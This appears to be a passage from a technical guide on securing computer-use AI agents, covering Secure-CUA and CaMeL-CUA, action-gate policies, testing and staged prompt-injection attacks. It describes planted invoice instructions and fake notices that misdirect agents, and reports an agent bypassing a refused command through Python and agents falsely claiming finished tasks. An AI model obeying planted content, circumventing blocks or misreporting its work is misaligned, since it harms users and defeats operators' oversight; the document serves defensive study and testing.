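The forum attack on CaMeL-CUA turned an upvote into a downvote on another post without changing which branch the program took. The fake notice claimed that the site had remapped its voting controls, gave false coordinates and warned agents against finding the button in the usual way. Choudhary and colleagues compare this to a well-known software attack that overwrites the address a program is about to jump to. In both cases, the same instruction acts on the wrong target.

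Foerster and colleagues also left out CaMeL's rules on values, because a click's coordinates alone give a rule nothing meaningful to check. Their results therefore cover only the plan. A gate could supply some of the missing meaning by using a hit test to identify the element at those coordinates.

### Secure-CUA's two requirements

Choudhary and colleagues designed Secure-CUA to protect the choice of action and of where to click. It divides each view of the screen into a trusted part $o_t^T$, such as the application's own buttons and labels, and an untrusted part $o_t^U$, such as reviews, messages and advertisements.

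The first requirement, generation integrity, says that untrusted content may affect the agent's decision only in ways fixed beforehand:

$$\text{Generate}(U, H_t, (o_t^T, o_t^U)) = f_t^{\text{act}}\big(o_t^T,\ f_t^{\text{end}}(o_t^U)\big)$$

Here $f_t^{\text{end}}$ specifies which facts the agent may take from the untrusted part, and $f_t^{\text{act}}$ how those facts may affect the action. For an invoice, $f_t^{\text{end}}$ might return only the amount due, and $f_t^{\text{act}}$ might allow that number only in the amount field. The agent then cannot act on an instruction in the scan to change the bank details.

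The second requirement, grounding integrity, says that untrusted content must not move the click:

$$\text{Target}\big[\text{Ground}(a_t, (o_t^T, o_t^U))\big] = \text{Target}\big[\text{Ground}(a_t, o_t^T)\big] = d_t$$

$\text{Target}$ is the control that receives the input, and $d_t$ is the control the agent meant to use. If the agent means to click "Cancel", the click has to land on "Cancel" regardless of what the scan shows.

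### How one step runs

Secure-CUA meets these requirements by committing to a small program for each action before any model reads the untrusted content.

1. A browser extension covers every untrusted region with a numbered block. A tag on the block gives the kind of element, its approximate length and whether it is clickable. The software removes the hidden text from the interface tree too.
2. The main model sees the user's instruction, the history and the masked screen, and writes a short program that produces one action.
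3. An interpreter runs the program. If the program asks a question about a numbered region, a separate model sees that region with unrelated content hidden, and answers in a fixed format, such as a number or yes/no.
4. A third model finds the target on the masked screen. It receives the description of the control but not the text to type.
5. The software checks the target, as described earlier for clicks, inserts the text and sends the input. It masks the inserted text in later screenshots.

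If the accounting program were a web application, the program for one step might be:

```
amount = query(7, "What is the total amount due?", float)
if amount <= 2000:
    emit(Type("the amount field of the new bill", amount))
else:
    emit(Click("the 'Flag for review' button"))
```

Region 7 is the scan. The answer can determine which of the two branches runs and supply the amount, but it can't change the question, the field or the button. The rules for free text are stricter. If the program requests the supplier's name, the interpreter receives only a reference to it, and the software fetches the actual text when typing it. The program can compare that text with a fixed string, but it can't join it to other text or use it to describe a button.

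On the twelfth invoice, the design stops the misdirected click, because the model that looks for "Cancel" never sees the fake notice. It doesn't stop the misreading, because the model that answers questions can still mistake a 3 for an 8. That model also reads the planted instruction about the late fee and may return the inflated amount, 1,950. The amount still has to be compared with a purchase order because, as Choudhary and colleagues say, the system limits how answers are used but doesn't guarantee that they are correct.

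### What the evaluation measured

Choudhary and colleagues used 400 WebArena tasks, 100 each on a forum, a shop, the shop's administration pages and GitLab. They ran every task five times with each of three current models (Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol), for 6,000 runs of Secure-CUA.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Mean time per task | Mean tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 55.12% | 141 s | 375,000 |
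| Secure-CUA | 53.55% | 426 s | 414,000 |
| CaMeL-CUA | 13.17% | 408 s | 182,000 |

The 53.55% shows that the protection leaves most of the agent's usefulness intact. It doesn't measure how many attacks the system stops, because nobody attacked the agents in these runs.

The average loss is small, but the differences between models are larger. With Gemini, Secure-CUA did better than the unprotected agent on all four sites, by 20.4 percentage points on the administration pages. With Opus, its largest loss on any site was 13.4 points. Choudhary and colleagues suggest that dividing the work may help a model handle crowded pages. A developer should measure the effect with their own model.

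CaMeL-CUA's low score is roughly in line with Foerster and colleagues' own results, in which UI-TARS completed 15.0% of 339 OSWorld tasks on the first attempt. The comparison somewhat disadvantages CaMeL-CUA because it used the older GPT-5 as its planner throughout and had to write the whole plan at the start, while Secure-CUA writes a new program after each look at the screen.

The extra time is harder to accept. At three times the duration, the 52-minute invoice run would take more than two and a half hours and exceed its 90-minute limit. Some of the extra time goes on questions about hidden content, which averaged 11 per task. Almost half asked for free text. This matters for the choice of design because, according to Choudhary and colleagues, the system in *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* allows only fixed types of answer and returns them to the main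 model without controlling how it uses them.

### Where the security guarantee comes from

The claim that Secure-CUA resists attacks rests on a proof by induction. At the start of a run, no step has broken either requirement. If every step so far has met both, the next program depends only on trusted content and permitted answers, the search for the target uses only the masked screen, and the software sends nothing else, so the next step meets both too. Every step in the run therefore meets both requirements, even against an attacker who knows the system and adapts to it.

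The proof assumes that the model finds the right control on the masked screen, so ordinary grounding mistakes can still happen. It also assumes that trusted and untrusted content have been separated correctly. Choudhary and colleagues wrote the labels by hand, with 18 entries for the forum, 24 for the shop, 66 for GitLab and 123 for the administration pages. The administration pages needed the most because outsiders supply so much of what an administrator sees, including customer names, addresses and search terms. If one of those fields has no label, its text reaches the main model as if it were trusted.

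Labels can also go out of date. Each rule finds its region by a name in the page's code. If a redesign changes that name, the rule would match nothing and the region could appear unmasked. Hiding everything by default and listing the parts the model may see would be safer, for the same reason that an allow-list is safer than a deny-list for keys.

Secure-CUA works only on web pages so far, but the company could use the same idea in its desktop program. The scans always appear in the same pane, so the application can cover that pane with a solid rectangle in every screenshot it sends to the model that chooses clicks. A separate model, with no access to the mouse or keyboard, can read each scan and return the supplier, invoice number, amount and due date. The application should also cover the file names in the inbox list, because suppliers choose those, and the agent can select invoices by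 row number instead. A fake notice about the "Cancel" button would then never reach the model that chooses clicks, although an inflated amount still could.

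## Testing a gate and keeping it in use

A complete policy for the invoice run combines action quotas with limits on programs, clicks, keys and text. The format here is invented because no existing tool supports all of these rules. Cua Driver could enforce the program rule and some of the text limits, but the rest needs custom code.

```
program:     com.example.Accounting only
rectangle:   the program's current window    # (400, 200) to (3000, 2000) at launch
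controls:    inbox rows, "New bill", "Save", "Submit for payment",
             "Confirm", "Cancel"             # single left clicks, no modifiers
other input: scroll in the inbox list; wait up to 30 s; no drags or held keys
keys:        tab
text:        only in the four bill fields; at most 60 characters;
             plain and accented Latin characters; no line breaks or tabs
supplier:    must be in approved_suppliers
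amount:      two decimal places, below 5000
quotas:      600 actions, 250 clicks, 40 submissions, 31400.00 in total,
             60 s between submissions, 90 minutes
duplicate:   one submission per supplier and invoice number
approval:    before "Confirm", ask a person if the account differs from
             approved_suppliers or the amount from the purchase order
refusals:    stop after 3 in a row or 20 in total
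errors:      refuse if a rule can't get the data it needs
```

"Cancel" is on the list so the agent can back out of a bill. The supplier list and the purchase orders are in files the agent can't edit.

The actions in this table come from different points in a run, with coordinates in the model's image.

| Proposed action | Verdict | Rule responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Click at (1300, 800), outside the window | Refuse | rectangle |
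| Click "Submit for payment" at (1180, 742) | Allow | All rules pass |
| Click "Delete bill" | Refuse | controls |
| Type "Müller" in the supplier field | Allow | All rules pass |
| Type "480.00" and a line break in the amount field | Refuse | text |
| Press Backspace to correct a typing error | Refuse | keys |
| Press "Q + Command" | Refuse | keys |
| Click "Confirm" on a bill with an unfamiliar account number | Hold | approval |
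| Click "Confirm" for the 41st time | Refuse | quotas |
| Click "Confirm" on a £380 bill for goods the company has sent back | Allow | All rules pass |

The last action does harm because it pays money the company no longer owes, even though the supplier, account and amount are all correct. To stop that payment, the gate would need the warehouse's list of returned goods. Refusing Backspace is a false block.

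### Testing each rule

The table can also serve as the first ten unit tests, each sending one action to the gate and checking the verdict. Every rule needs at least one action it should allow and one it should refuse, and numerical limits need a test on each side. With the window in its launch position, the rectangle rule should allow a point at x = 400 and refuse one at x = 3000. The gate should allow the 600th action and refuse the 601st.

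Each test should also check which rule refused the action. The point (1300, 800) lies outside the accounting program, so the program rule would refuse that click too. If someone deleted the rectangle rule, a test that checked only the verdict would still pass. Cua Driver's refusal codes help because it returns one code when a permitted tool is aimed at the wrong program and another when the manifest leaves the tool out. Cua advises operators to try both kinds of refused call, and one call that should succeed, before they leave an agent unattended.

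Missing data needs its own tests. If the tester renames the supplier file, the gate should refuse every click on "Confirm". Prohibitions are easy to get wrong here. For example, a rule that refuses accounts on a fraud list will allow every account if the list fails to load and the gate treats it as empty. LEANGUARD, a system that checks agents' tool calls against formal rules, avoids this by treating a failed lookup as an error and refusing the call (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026).

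A script can also generate equivalent versions of one input, which should all get the same verdict. Cmd+Shift+Q has 90 spellings, given six key orders, five names for the Command key and three styles of capitals. An allow-list would refuse all 90 even if it failed to convert them to canonical form, so the script also has to vary permitted keys. "Tab", "TAB" and " tab " should all pass. For clicks, the script can target "Delete bill" by coordinates, by element number, and without coordinates while the cursor is already on the button.

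### Breaking the rules on purpose

Ordinary runs rarely reveal a fault in the gate, so the tests need to catch it. Mutation testing measures whether they can. A script makes copies of the gate, puts one deliberate fault in each, and runs the tests on every copy. If all the tests pass on a copy, they have missed its fault. Faults in the invoice policy might include a deleted rectangle rule, a submission quota of 400 instead of 40, or an extra key on the allow-list. Zhu and Wang used the same method when they damaged their route maps.

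Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, applied mutation testing to ten systems in which several AI agents share the work and each may use only certain tools. They built 1,084 faulty versions of these systems and tried three kinds of test suite that imitate common practice: a developer's quick checks, a random sample, and tests of whether tasks succeed. The suites caught only 40% to 56% of the faults that let an agent make a forbidden tool call. They caught the smallest share, 19% to 28%, when the fault was a deleted restriction, although in this framework deleting a restriction wasn't enough on its own to make the tool usable.

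A suite with a separate test for every forbidden pairing of agent and tool caught every detectable fault, but this was guaranteed because the study counted a fault as detectable only if one of that suite's tests could reveal it. The other suites were weaker because deleting a restriction doesn't break any ordinary task, so only a test that tries the forbidden action is likely to reveal the change. The same is true of action gates.

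Extra permissions are hard to catch because people usually base tests on the written policy, which doesn't mention accidental permissions. *Text2NGAC* (2026) describes a system that uses language models to turn written policies into access rules. The system's checker based its tests on sentences in the policy, so it couldn't detect a permission that no sentence supported. The developers found this gap when they first ran the checker on deliberately broken policies.

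A script can test every possible key chord, since there are only about 1,280. It can send each one to the gate in a test mode that returns verdicts without pressing any keys, and check that only Tab gets through.

### Replaying good runs

The operator can test a new policy on logs of good runs before using it. A script gives the gate each recorded action with the screen data from that moment and lists every refusal. A person then decides whether the task needed the refused actions. Because the recorded actions stay the same, any difference in refusals between two versions of the policy comes from the rules, not the model's choices.

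*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compared three guards on database writes, using scripted trials and a replay of 3,456 recorded proposals from three models. In the trials, something harmless changed just before a write. A guard that refused after any change blocked all of the safe writes, one that refused when the record's version number had changed blocked 80%, and one that rechecked the specific conditions for the write blocked none. The replay ranked the guards in the same order. However, the third guard missed all five extra hazards because nobody had included them in its conditions.

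If the gate refuses none of the roughly 5,000 actions in ten good invoice runs, the true rate of false blocks could still be as high as about 3 in 5,000. Replay also can't show how an agent would respond to a refusal, and it doesn't test what happens if the screen changes between the check and the click, because the recorded screen can't change during that time.

### Staging attacks

For a staged attack, the tester needs a copy of the accounting program connected to a fake bank. The tester plants a hostile invoice, runs the agent, and then inspects the copy's payments, supplier records and settings. The gate's log can't replace this inspection because it covers only actions that went through the gate, so it would miss a payment the agent made by writing to the import folder. The agent's own report isn't reliable either. In *CURA* (2026), a study of alarms for computer-use agents, 64 of 71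 failed runs ended with the agent claiming to have finished.

In *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested six coding agents this way on 23 programming tasks with planted attacks. Separate programs checked whether the agent had done the legitimate work and whether the attack had taken effect. When a protection could be turned off, the researchers ran the attacks both with and without it.

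| Protection | Attack checks met, off → on | Work checks met, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| No network access | 57.1% → 0.8% | 90.9% → 66.4% |
| List of permitted commands | 98.1% → 50.0% | 99.2% → 97.7% |
| List of blocked commands | 41.7% → 1.3% | 94.6% → 99.8% |

A tester needs both measurements because cutting off the network nearly eliminated the attacks but also stopped agents from downloading packages the work required. Each protection had its own tasks and attacks, so these figures don't show that blocking commands is generally better than permitting them.

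In one attack run, the gate in Qwen Code refused to run an unauthorised program, but the agent later started it through Python, which was on the list of permitted commands. After a refusal, an agent may pursue the same goal through other tools it is allowed to use.

The same kind of protection can work in one product and fail in another. Restricting file access cut attack success from 100% to zero in OpenAI's Codex CLI but left it at 97.5% in Claude Code, so operators need to test the exact product and settings they use.

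Some recent models, such as Claude Opus 5, rarely follow planted instructions, so an attack on them can fail even if the gate does nothing. The tester should first confirm that the attack succeeds with the gate off. If the model doesn't follow the instructions, a script can send the harmful clicks and text directly, as in the ceLLMate tests.

### False blocks and misses

Two rates summarise the results:

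$$\text{false-block rate} = \frac{\text{needed actions refused}}{\text{all needed actions}}, \qquad \text{miss rate} = \frac{\text{harmful actions allowed}}{\text{all harmful actions}}$$

An operator can estimate the false-block rate from ordinary runs, because nearly all the actions in those runs are needed. Estimating the miss rate requires harmful actions, which usually have to come from staged attacks, so the estimate depends heavily on which attacks the tester chose.

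Reducing a gate's false blocks often increases the number of dangerous actions it misses, and vice versa. In Claude Code's auto mode, a model reviews risky actions in two stages. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the fast first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 real actions and missed 6.6% of 52 dangerous ones. Adding a slower second stage, which rechecks the actions the first one flagged, cut false blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Because the test included only 52 dangerous actions, the true miss rate with both stages could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

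A low false-block rate can also mean that a gate is missing risks. *MirrorGuard* (2026) compared defences for computer-use agents on harmless desktop tasks, and one defence wrongly stopped an average of 22.2% of the tasks. General-purpose models used as checkers had low false-block rates, but only because they failed to recognise risks.

Even a rate that sounds low affects many long runs. If the gate wrongly refuses one needed action in 1,000, and each refusal is independent, the chance that a 480-action run has no false block is:

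$$(1 - 0.001)^{480} \approx 0.62$$

With five runs a day, about two would include a false block. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, only about 15% of runs would have none. For 95% of runs to have none, the rate would have to be about 1 in 9,400.

With fixed rules, false blocks tend to cluster. If a supplier's name contains a long dash, the text rule blocks it every time, while runs without that supplier are unaffected. Clustering makes false blocks easier to fix, because one correction removes a whole group of them.

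### Why operators loosen rules

Operators notice false blocks because someone has to restart the run or finish the task by hand. They may never find out about a harmful action the gate missed, and a blocked attack can look like just another interruption. Over time, this pushes them to loosen the rules.

The pressure to stop using a gate is strongest when its policy doesn't fit the work. Sankar and colleagues tested a policy that let agents read records but not change anything. It cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%, but agents completed only 12.5% of harmless tasks, down from 53.1%. A better-fitting policy reduces task success less. In *SkillGuard* (2026), a manifest that refused everything it didn't list lowered task success from 87.1% to 80.6%.

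People who use coding agents often remove checks. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026 about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules allowed any Python or Node.js program, which gives the agent nearly as much freedom as allowing every command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts turned off.

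Some operators may have the gate ask for approval instead of refusing an action, but that also weakens a rule if people approve without reading. In a study for Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers each saw one dangerous command among their permission prompts, and only 13.6% refused it. The share who refused fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic was also using the study to support its automatic reviewer.

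Any loosening of a rule should be as narrow as possible. For example, allowing Backspace in the bill fields is safer than switching to the deny-list, which would also let through Cmd+V and Cmd+Return. Each change needs a recorded reason and new tests, and the operator should rerun the old tests and staged attacks before using the new policy.

### What to tell the model after a refusal

A useful message tells the model what was wrong with the action and what to do next. Sankar and colleagues compared a bare denial with a message that named the broken rule and gave a hint, using five open models on customer-service tasks. With the fuller message, the agents recovered from 48 refusals instead of 34, and task success rose for four of the five models but fell from 75.9% to 71.2% for the largest. Each task ran only once per setting, so some differences may be due to chance.

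For the invoice run, the messages might be:

| Reason for refusal | Message to the model |
|---|---|
| Click outside the window | "The point is outside the accounting window. Take a new screenshot before trying again." |
| Line break in the amount | "This field accepts only an amount with two decimal places." |
| Click on "Delete bill" | "Deleting bills isn't part of this task. Leave the bill as it is." |
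| Amount differs from the purchase order | "This bill needs a person's review. Cancel it without changes and go to the next invoice." |

The last message deliberately leaves out the expected amount. Otherwise, the agent could type that number into the bill and pass the check, and nobody would find out why the invoice was different.

Anthropic sends Claude the reason for each refusal and instructs it to look for a safer approach and not to work around the block. The agent then usually finds another permitted way to do the same work, so most false blocks do little harm.

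### Stopping after repeated refusals

Claude Code stops the model and turns to the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. If no user is available, it ends the process. The invoice policy uses the same numbers.

Counting only consecutive refusals can miss repeated attempts, because a harmless action resets the count. An agent could try "Delete bill", press Tab and try again many times without reaching three refusals in a row. The limit on total refusals eventually stops it, but the gate can act sooner by also counting refusals for each bill or control. Some attempts, such as trying to open the gate's policy file, justify stopping the agent immediately.

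Cua Driver has a command that suspends the whole driver. Every later call fails until someone restarts the driver, so the agent can't continue through another session of it.

### Keeping useful logs

The log entry "click (1180, 742): allowed" is almost useless without the screen. Each entry should link the action to the screenshot the model used, the control under the click and the policy in force:

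```
run:         2026-10-07-a, action 143, 10:15:31
model saw:   screenshot 142
proposed:    left click (1180, 742)
dispatched:  (2972, 1869)
hit test:    button "Submit for payment", com.example.Accounting
policy:      hash 41be07c9
verdict:     allow, all rules passed
afterwards:  screenshot 143
```

The application, not the model, should fill in the screenshot number. Zheng, Long and colleagues found in database tests that a guard relying on version numbers supplied by the model allowed unsafe writes in 4.9% of decisions. It allowed none when the software used its own record of what the model had seen.

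The log needs to include allowed actions, because any harmful actions the gate missed will be among them. The operator can compare the log with the bank statement each week. If the log shows 40 clicks on "Confirm" and the bank shows 41 payments, the extra payment probably came through another route. The screenshots from one run take up about 240 MB, at half a megabyte each. They show suppliers' bank details, so the operator should restrict access to them and delete them on a fixed schedule. The agent's account shouldn't be able to read or change the log.

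### Retesting after an update

A gate that worked last month can fail after an update to any of the software around it.

| Update | What may change | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting program | Button names, shortcuts, what a button does | Each permitted control, by its effect on a test copy |
| Operating system | System shortcuts, permissions, coordinate units | Hit tests, clicks on marked targets, all key chords |
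| Driver or gate | Default settings, handling of missing files | All unit tests, including those with missing data |
| Model | Image size limits, action formats, use of batches | Coordinate conversion, complete runs, staged attacks |

Someone will soon notice if an update renames "Submit for payment", because the gate will block the unfamiliar button. But if an update makes "Save" submit the bill as well, the gate's decision stays the same and its tests still pass, so only a check of the program's records would reveal the change.

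The script that starts the run can compare the current versions of the program, operating system, driver and model with those that last passed the tests. If any version differs, it can refuse to start an unattended run. Zhu and Wang similarly require a new check of their route map whenever a command, script or other entry point changes.

Staged attacks become less useful as tests if the operator keeps adjusting the rules to stop the same ones. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, gave Anthropic one set of successful attacks on auto mode and withheld another. After Anthropic strengthened auto mode, Apollo tested it on the withheld set. Auto mode caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. An operator therefore needs some new attacks for each round of testing and should keep rerunning the old ones.
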